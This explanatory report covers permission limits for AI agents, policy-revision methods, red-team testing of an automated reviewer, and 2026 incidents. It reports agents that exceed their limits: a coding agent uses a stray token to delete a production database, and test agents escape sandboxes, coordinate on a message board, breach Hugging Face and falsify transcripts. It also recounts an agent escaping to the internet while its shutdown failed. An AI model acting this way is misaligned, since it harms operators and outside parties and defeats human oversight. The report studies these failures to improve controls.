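Some tools automate part of the revision process. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes a built-in command that scans up to 50 of a user's recent sessions for calls that occurred three or more times. It proposes up to 20 of them for automatic approval, leaving out calls that can change anything or run arbitrary code. Leaving those out removes most of the danger. But the command scans sessions from every project and saves the rules in one, so a call that is common in a test project can end up automatically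 approved in a sensitive one.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Users widen many limits without a proposal or a review. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule for automatically approving shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

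The share with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Each of these choices can outlast the task that prompted it. A user who wants to stop one interruption may permanently allow a whole class of commands, and the policy owner may never find out. Anthropic published the figures to support making auto mode the default. They predate that change, so they may not describe current behaviour.

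The broad rules that auto mode ignores stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. This could surprise an engineer who leaves auto mode to check production changes by hand, because any command those rules allow would run without a prompt.

Apache Magpie's *permission-audit* documents a tool for finding overly broad permission rules, which it says people add "just for this session" and then forget. The tool lists known dangerous patterns in the settings file and removes them only after the operator confirms the exact changes. It also suggests narrow, read-only rules that would save the user some prompts. But it recognises only the exact patterns on its list, so it misses rules that are worded slightly differently and have the same effect. Giving each rule an expiry date would remove those too.

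### Incidents and near misses

An incident or near miss can show that the policy lacks a rule. For example, if an airline's agent cancels a booking without looking up its date, the owner can make the look-up a precondition, so that the enforcement point blocks the cancellation until the agent has done it.

A rule written after an incident often fits that incident too closely. Suppose the GitHub assistant responds to "clean up the PR" by overwriting a shared branch's history. If a new rule bans only the exact command it used, the assistant could still do the same thing through another tool, but banning all pushes would also block its build fixes.

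The people responding to an incident may need to block an action before a full review. A permanent rule should also have the approval of the affected system's owner, who knows what legitimate work the rule would stop.

### ActGov: drafting rules with a model and checking them with a solver

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, published in September, describe a way to draft such rules without giving the drafting model control of the live policy. The process runs before deployment:

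1. A language model receives the tools' specifications, records of harmless tasks and records of observed failures. The harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and the failures reveal missing conditions.
2. The model proposes a small set of changes. Its instructions forbid exceptions for individual test cases. Evidence from attacks may remove or restrict a permission, but never grant one.
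3. A solver looks for a situation in which the proposed policy would violate a safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the policy and the solver tries again.
4. When no violations remain, administrators review the rules and confirm them. The system then freezes the policy and passes it to the runtime monitor.

The solver can do this because ActGov describes every call with a limited set of facts, each with a fixed list of possible values. Some facts, such as whether a call deletes something, come directly from the system. For others, such as whether an email address came from the user or from untrusted text, a model chooses the value from the list. The rest combine these facts.

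Let r be a combination of facts, v the decision on the call, P the policy and A the safety requirement. The solver looks for:

some r and v such that P(r, v) holds and A(r, v) does not

Suppose the requirement is that no data goes to an address taken from untrusted text. The solver might find that a draft policy allows such a transfer when the recipient is a calendar guest. It would return that case as a counterexample, and the model would have to revise the policy to block it.

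One of the resulting rules, which covers the assistant's mistake, blocks forced overwrites of a repository's history unless the user's task explicitly calls for one. The rule applies to any action with that effect, however the user worded the request, and does not affect ordinary pushes.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds, with people reviewing them. The table shows the AgentDyn results.

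| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGov | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

The completion rates are for tasks without an attack. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov, while completion fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. Progent, which has a model write rules for each task, completed at most 21.7% of the AgentDyn tasks. But with DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, Progent completed 81.6% of tasks and ActGov completed 75.5%.

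Human reviewers contributed to these results. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues removed the human review, cut the process to five rounds and used half the training data. Attacks still succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but the completion rate depended heavily on the drafting model. It was 53.3% with DeepSeek-v4-pro and about 30% with each of the other two.

The policies also transferred badly. A policy developed on AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of tasks, compared with 60.0% under a policy developed for AgentDyn. An organisation that gives an agent a new type of work should therefore expect to revise the policy, even if a solver has verified it.

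The solver's proof covers only the written safety requirements and the facts in ActGov's list. If the model wrongly labels an attacker's address as the user's own, the monitor can apply a correct rule and still allow the email.

### A measured revision of an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is harder to revise than a set of rules. Adding a rule that refuses an action cannot allow anything new, provided refusals take priority over permissions. Changing the instructions or information given to a reviewing model can improve some of its decisions and worsen others, so the team has to measure both.

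Anthropic used a two-week project with Apollo Research to revise auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving auto mode's reviewer more information, including whether a repository is public, the version-control status of the user's files, and rules for handling data.

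Apollo then tested the new version on held-out attacks, which Anthropic never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of these attacks that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out attacks, which the developer has never examined, are better evidence of whether the change works more generally. If a developer fixes ten known attacks, the reviewer may have learned to recognise only those ten, and it would do very well when retested on them. The overall fall from 12% to 7% combines results from both sets.

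The 2% also matters more than it seems because it applies to a much larger group. Suppose the reviewer initially misses 120 of 1,000 new attacks. After the revision, it catches 60 of those but misses about 18 of the 880 it used to catch. Total misses fall to 78, a reduction of about a third rather than half.

The same team produced both the held-out and the shared attacks, so a different attacker might do better. Anthropic also cautions that the attacks were deliberately malicious, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. It did not publish a matching figure for wrongful blocks, so it is unclear whether the reviewer also began blocking more legitimate actions.

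### How many clean runs justify a wider limit

An owner who wants to widen a limit will often point out that nothing has gone wrong so far. How much this proves depends on the number of runs. If each run fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on ε is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

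The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in the next 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, its owner can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, though it may be far lower. With one failure, the same 1% bound requires about 475 runs. The owner should also report the counts behind the rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures unless the report states the number of trials and how the rate was rounded.

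*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this formula to agents that earn the right to act without approval, and gives two reasons why the real evidence is usually weaker. An agent's repeated actions on the same resource are related, so 300 payments of the same monthly invoice provide much less evidence than 300 different payments. Also, if a person approved every action, the clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work. The record then bounds the failure rate with review, but the owner needs the rate without review. One remedy is to record what the agent proposed before review and count each proposal that the reviewer rightly rejected as a failure.

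Undetected failures weaken the evidence further. If monitoring detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n, and 300 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above 2%.

The count starts again with a new model, tool or task, because the formula assumes that past and future runs have the same failure rate. A new model may interpret "clean up" differently, an updated tool may offer a delete option that the agent did not have before, and a new task may expose the agent to text from strangers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates of this kind depend on assumptions about modelling and transfer that audits do not test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for a benchmark of agents that work on computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim of less than 1% damage.

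After a model change, the old runs no longer support the numerical bound. They are still useful background, and the owner may reasonably expect a similar model to behave similarly. Evidence about a fixed control is more likely to remain valid. If GitHub refuses every write from a read-only token, it will do so whichever model proposes the write.

The number of runs needed also limits what an owner can learn from experience. An agent that completes 20 tasks a day needs 15 days to reach 300 clean runs but 150 days to reach 3,000, and its model may well change before then. For an action that would be unacceptable even once in 1,000 runs, the owner will rarely have enough clean runs to justify removing the limit. A spending cap or a required approval is a sounder basis for allowing such an action.

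### A revision procedure

A careful revision has six steps: a trigger, a proposal, a replay on old logs, approval, a staged release and, if necessary, a rollback.

OpenAI recommends writing down in advance what triggers a new review, including when an agent gains tools, access to data or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. The owner can add thresholds for the three signals, such as 90 days without use, eight leases in ten tasks or any unauthorised effect. The proposal should then state which permissions would change, which records support the change and what would justify reversing it.

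Uber's Policy Simulator replays past access attempts through two copies of the authorisation system, one with the current policies and one with the proposed change. It reruns the current policies because the logged decisions may reflect older ones. Any difference between the two sets of results therefore comes from the change. The simulator uses the last 30 days of detailed records and 90 days of broader ones. When a change removes a grant, the simulation starts automatically, and the report is ready in about 30 seconds.

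Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similar tool that reports each difference as access gained, access revoked or unknown. The tool can't evaluate rules with conditions, and it fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries. An agent making one call every ten seconds would reach that limit in about 14 hours.

Replays are less reliable for agents than for ordinary software. An agent that meets a refusal tries something else, so after the first decision that the new policy changes, the log may not show what the agent would have done. A replay of a wider policy also can't include actions that the agent never attempted under the old one. Testing rules that depend on earlier actions requires complete sessions in their original order. Uber's detailed records keep only one copy of each combination of user, action and resource, which is enough for its own rules but not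 for testing a rule such as "no external message after reading private data". A team can fill some of these gaps by running the agent on test tasks under the new policy.

The approver should see the replay results next to the proposed change. At Uber, a designated reviewer can refresh the simulation in case other changes have made it out of date, and can simulate several pending changes together. Testing changes together is especially important for agents, because two added permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination.

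A staged release limits the damage from anything the replay missed. Before a narrower policy takes effect, the enforcement point can log the requests it would refuse while still allowing them. The owner can introduce a wider policy on a few tasks with short leases. Uber found that gradual release was not enough by itself, because a badly configured rollback trigger or unusual traffic could let a faulty policy spread everywhere undetected.

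Rolling back means restoring the previous policy version, which the team should keep ready. If the faulty change made the policy too narrow, rolling back restores access, and someone then has to rerun the work that failed. If the change made the policy too wide, the team also has to revoke any leases and tokens issued under it, stop any work started with them, and search the log for every action that only the wider policy allowed.

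## Incidents of 2026 and the limits changed after them

Organisations rarely publish how an agent's limits failed, but several failures in 2026 became public in enough detail to compare the intended limit with the one actually enforced. In the first, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database. The others involved OpenAI's own agents, which got out of test and training environments or did more on the web than anyone had asked.

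### The PocketOS deletion

The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry). PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

PocketOS founder Jer Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*) and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) agree on most of what happened. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request. Railway's API, the interface programs use to control its service, carried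 out the deletion immediately. Crane says it took nine seconds. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

PocketOS had intended two limits. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and the agent's instructions warned against destructive commands the user had not requested. Nothing enforced either limit. Railway checked only that the token was valid, and it was valid for everything in the account.

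Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with full permissions. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which the user can narrow further to one environment, and says Crane's token was of the broadest type. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

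Both could be partly right. A token for the staging environment would presumably have kept the agent out of production. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the workspace and project tokens restrict where an agent can act, not what it can do there, and Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

Nobody received a warning before the deletion. Crane discovered the loss and within ten minutes contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. More than 30 hours later, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. By then, rental businesses had spent Saturday morning dealing with customers whose bookings they could not find, and Crane was helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway did recover the database. Cooper said this took 30 minutes once his team had connected with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from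 Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

Railway changed its controls afterwards. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, and Railway extended that window to deletions made through the API. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway would reassess its token permissions as well, though Abdelwahab promises only to review how clearly the choices are presented to users. Crane's post describes restoring the old backup and consulting lawyers, but no change to the agent's own permissions. Neither account mentions a change by Cursor.

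The undo window is a good control because it applies to the deletion itself, no matter who requests it or why. But it doesn't reduce the token's permissions, and it only helps if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. Crane asked for further controls, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the agent in this case used a token it found on disk to bypass the safer routes Railway had already built. An agent could bypass the new connection in the same way as long as such tokens still work.

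### OpenAI's evaluations and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

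Each agent worked in a sandbox designed to have no direct internet access and installed software through an internal service. The agents taking this test were also meant to work separately. But agents got around the network isolation more than once between late May and July, and they used a shared internal service to leave one another messages.

OpenAI had also removed safeguards it uses in its products, including system prompts, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Auto-review. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the test was meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities. That is a good reason to switch off refusals, but a weaker one for leaving out the monitors that read a model's reasoning, since watching an agent need not lower its score. OpenAI was already running those monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents,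 but not on these evaluations.

OpenAI later tested how much difference the missing safeguards would have made:

- With ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100.
- Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in a set of runs from the incident.
- The monitoring system in use by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

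These results probably overstate how effective the monitors were. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour, so the last figure does not show what the monitors available in early July would have caught.

The test also encouraged the agents to keep going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Stuck agents began looking for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

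OpenAI calls this behaviour misaligned, but much of it resembles extreme overeagerness, because the agents were still trying to finish an assigned task. Some, however, set their own tasks aside to help the group.

The agents' own judgement did not reliably limit their actions. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, but continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, wrote "GO" on the message board. Others read the same messages and refused to take part.

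### The warnings before 19 July

OpenAI received several signals before it understood what was happening. The table combines its August account with the technical report it published the same day.

| Date | Signal | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | An internal team | The significance did not reach those who led the July response |
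| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the shared service failed | Incident responders | They took the service offline and closed known routes, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
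| 19 July | An alert about unusual calls linked to internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the test and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders to the June alert had already worked out that ExploitGym agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Two groups therefore knew the relevant facts before 5 July, which makes the failure harder to explain. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how its processes had allowed it.

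On 5 and 6 July, responders revoked the agents' credentials, removed a credential that many workloads shared and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about. The same research model was still being tested, and OpenAI had trained it while agents could reach both the message board and the internet, so a response that would have been reasonable for an ordinary software flaw was not enough. Agents had internet access again the day after the evaluations resumed.

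Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, which the agents had also attacked. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident response.

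Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using that family of research models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

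### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI's August announcements describe changes in four areas related to agents' limits, besides the wider monitoring and the 30-minute rule for pausing an unexplained alert.

- **Isolation.** Workloads that run code written by a model need stronger sandboxes. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that breaking into one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
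- **Standing privileges.** OpenAI reduced the access that workloads hold permanently and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.
- **Escalation.** The incident response plan is to have clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and which teams have to respond.
- **Stopping and restarting.** The plan is also to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI decided separately whether each workload could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that.

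OpenAI also made these changes because it had concluded on 7 August that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. According to Fortune (2026), the company told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

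OpenAI was not the only developer to report trouble with its tests. Anthropic made a disclosure about misconfigured evaluations in July 2026.

### Government websites and the second pause

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to access Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In the other, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online.

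In the SEC case, the instruction seems to have been the main limit on the agents. They were allowed to read the information, which was already public, so a rule that protected only confidential data would not have stopped them from posting it, but a rule against posting anything to an outside site would have. In the other case, the agents, like the one at PocketOS, had access to a working credential that nobody had given them for the task.

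OpenAI warned the agencies. The SEC said no nonpublic information was accessed, and the Department of Education found no evidence that its website was affected. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Within hours of this disclosure, OpenAI announced a second pause in training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate event on 20 September, although the timing had suggested that the government cases caused it.

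That event happened during a training task that involved searching the web. The agent's traffic was supposed to go to an offline copy of the web, but the agent got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's August rule allows responders half an hour.

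IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second held, but detection limits harm only if something then stops the run. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. That is fair for containment and shutdown, although detection had improved a great deal since the early summer.

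The second pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further against attack. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports, but did not announce this until 23 October.

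Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, which matches the time since the incident on 20 September. OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, then announced a wider pause on 25 September. If the wider pause began that day, it lasted about six days.

Since training resumed, OpenAI has run all reinforcement learning on frontier models in an offline environment with stored web pages, so that models can practise searching without contacting outside services. Some connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor the experiments. The criteria for authorising new training now include continuous security testing.

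During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from sandboxes, reach unauthorised services and communicate between tasks that should be separate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models for this. According to Radar Digital, the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and poor configurations, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI reported no simple route to the internet that its monitoring would miss, but accepts that future models may find one.

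This kind of testing is better evidence than a design review, because the network controls had already been strengthened once and still had a gap. But it cannot show that no route exists. On 22 October, the day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's assurance about the new environment is therefore provisional.

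### Where each failure lay

A control can fail because the limit is wrong or breakable, because a sound control does not cover the route or workload in question, or because no one acts on a warning. Too little is known about the government websites case to classify it, but the other three cases clearly differ in how their controls failed.

| Case | The limit | Its coverage | The warning |
|---|---|---|---|
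| PocketOS | A token for the whole account, for a job that involved only domains | The undo window applied to the dashboard but not the API | None before the deletion |
| Hugging Face | Network isolation that agents could get around | Reasoning monitors and product safeguards did not run on the test | Signals in May, June and early July did not lead to a lasting stop |
| 20 September | A gap in the network restrictions | Monitoring covered the run | It came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed |

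A narrower token or a delay before permanent deletion could have saved PocketOS's database. Better alerts would not have, because no person can respond within nine seconds. At OpenAI, by contrast, about eight weeks passed between the first observation of disallowed internet access and the alert that exposed the problem. Limits on fast, irreversible actions have to work without anyone's attention, but people have time to respond to an attack that develops over days if they recognize it.

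The failure to pass on warnings seems to have done the most harm in the Hugging Face case. The isolation depended partly on software with unknown flaws, which are hard to guard against. But people at OpenAI had seen the agents cross the boundary weeks before the break-in. If the July responders had recognised the messages as coordination between agents, they would have had a strong reason to keep the test closed after fixing the software.

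OpenAI's new rules on who can stop a run may not address everything that went wrong in June. According to the technical report, on-call staff advised that stopping was not required. If they lacked the authority to stop the run, clearer authority would help. If they had it and judged the risk to be low, they needed a rule requiring a stop whenever an agent is outside its network limits. The escalation rules could provide that rule if they define such triggers precisely. The September failure was different because the automatic mechanism that should have ended the run did not work. Only a test of the shutdown itself is likely to reveal that kind of fault in advance.

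Coverage is the easiest of the three to check. Railway already had an undo window and OpenAI already had monitors, so neither needed to invent a control. Each could have listed the routes to a dangerous effect, or the workloads that used a capable model, and marked where its existing controls did not apply.

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in how others judge the events. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and has consulted lawyers, while Railway wants developers to keep using agents on its platform. Crane also relies on the agent's list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. An agent's account of its actions is weak evidence, and Railway's record of the request is more reliable.

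OpenAI wrote the fullest account of the Hugging Face incident and chose what to include. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently and published their own report. Their work is more important because METR found that the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The September account has less outside support so far, since the press reports of the escape and the failed shutdown rely largely on OpenAI's statements.

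The best-supported facts are those that parties with different interests agree on. Crane and Railway both say that the API deleted the volume immediately, and Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations. The claim that monitors would have prevented the break-in lacks this kind of agreement. OpenAI's test indicates when its improved system would have paged someone, but when an alert reached the on-call staff on 27 June, they let the run continue.

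## Who is responsible for each decision

After the June alert at OpenAI, it was unclear who had the authority to stop the ExploitGym run. An organisation can avoid this uncertainty by deciding beforehand who sets each limit, who approves exceptions, and who may stop or restart an agent.

Two documents from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's enterprise guide and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, divide responsibility for these decisions. In the Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out duties for developers, deployers and cloud platforms under ten principles, including least privilege and human oversight.

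### How the two documents divide the decisions

The table shows which parties each document involves in six decisions. O stands for OpenAI's guide, S for the Singapore Consensus and a dash for neither. "Developer" covers both the company that trains the model and the one that builds the agent. Neither document uses the terms ceiling, envelope or baseline in this sense, so the match is approximate.

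| Decision | Developer | Platform operator | Deploying organisation | Its security team | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the ceiling | S: rules some actions out entirely | – | – | O: limits access to critical systems and sensitive data | – |
| Set the envelope | – | – | O, S: decides how much authority to delegate | – | – |
| Approve an exception | – | – | O, S: decides which actions need approval | – | S: confirms some actions |
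| Stop a run | S: builds the stop mechanism | O: gives responders the means to stop it; S: may have to reverse its effects | O, S: decides when to intervene | O: stops unsafe work | S: can shut the agent down |
| Restart it | – | – | O: records what is required | – | – |
| Widen the baseline | S: uses performance data to relax approvals | – | O, S: decides when to expand | O: confirms that someone approved it | – |

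According to OpenAI, responsibility depends on who runs the agent. A company that runs it on its own infrastructure manages the credentials and access controls, and the model provider only supplies the model. If a provider runs the agent as a service, it has to secure the service and keep each customer's data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what it can reach, how much authority it has and when it needs approval. If the provider also stores credentials, it has to protect them and enforce their limits, but the customer has to choose those limits and check that they work.

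OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. This benefits OpenAI, which sells agents, but it is also hard to avoid because only the customer knows which of its records are sensitive and which payments would commit it to a contract.

The two documents differ over who sets the upper limit on an agent's permissions. Bengio and colleagues ask the agent's developer to decide which actions are entirely outside its scope, while OpenAI tells the customer's security team to define the limits around critical systems. Both sets of limits are probably necessary. A developer can rule out an action for every customer, such as disabling the agent's stop button, but it can't know that one customer keeps a token for its live database in an unrelated file.

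Proposals also differ over who may loosen a limit. Bengio and colleagues want developers to use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements. OpenAI wants the customer's security team to confirm that someone has approved each increase in authority. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it made the decision as the developer, using data from its own testers and users. Customers who did nothing got the new setting.

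Restarting an agent is the least settled decision. OpenAI tells companies to write down what must happen before an agent resumes, but not who should decide that it has happened. Bengio and colleagues do not address the question. OpenAI announced in August that its own incident plan would specify who can approve a restart. Its customers would benefit from the same rule.

Neither document assigns any of the six decisions to third parties whose systems an agent may affect, such as Railway or Hugging Face, though these third parties may control the most useful safeguard. For example, Railway's undo window now covers deletions that any customer's agent makes through the company's API, even if the customer set the agent's limits badly.

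### Conflicts of interest

The team that wants the work done often controls the agent's limits. If a finance team's invoice agent keeps stopping at subscription renewals, the team can allow renewals and will notice the saved time at once. The legal department, which would have to deal with a bad contract, may not hear about the change until much later.

The person who approves an action may bear none of the harm. The car-rental businesses that lost their bookings had no say in how PocketOS stored its tokens, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests. Those harmed can usually only ask for a remedy afterwards. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence.

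Vendors set the defaults, and few customers change them, as GitHub's workflow permissions showed. Permissive defaults benefit a vendor by letting its agent finish more work with fewer interruptions, but the vendor can also lose customers after a widely reported deletion. Customers can't easily tell which incentive mattered more, especially when the vendor also ran the tests that support its choice.

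Security teams tend to have the opposite bias, because their colleagues notice the incidents they fail to prevent but seldom notice the useful work they block. A security team that set every envelope and approved every exception would probably refuse too much.

### The case for separating roles, and its cost

The usual remedy is to have one person request authority and another grant it. The approver has no stake in the requester's deadline. A bad decision is also easier to trace, because the request and the approval have different names on them.

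Sending decisions to a second person causes delay, and the amount depends on how many are sent. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 agent actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. If a separate security team took ten minutes over each one, review would take 120 hours in total. If the team reviewed only the seven that the automated reviewer refused, it would take 70 minutes.

Separate approval is more practical for changes to the limits than for individual actions. The owner can approve a temporary permission within the existing limits, but someone outside the team must approve wider limits. That person needs enough information to judge the request. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they can learn very little from the name of a familiar service.

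Stopping and restarting an agent require different rules. One person should be able to stop an agent, since a mistaken stop usually only delays work, though an agent halted partway through moving a database can leave the data in a broken state. A restart is rarely as urgent, so it can wait for approval from someone who is not responsible for the delayed work. That person should check that the cause of the stop is fixed and that no delegated work is still running.

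A small company may not have a second person to approve decisions. At PocketOS, the founder created the token, and there may have been no security team to review it. Such a company has to rely more on limits built into other people's systems. A waiting period can partly replace a second approver, because it gives the same person time to notice a mistake.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of these duties. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The articles most relevant to an agent's limits apply only to high-risk systems. The table summarises these articles as they appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

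| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life |
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 26, deployer duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |
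| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an employee who clicks "approve" but has no power to refuse would not meet this requirement. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that deletes all its agents' logs after 30 days would normally break this rule.

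Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Act does not cover much of what is in the earlier table. It does not specify who may restart an agent, and it generally doesn't require a second approver. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

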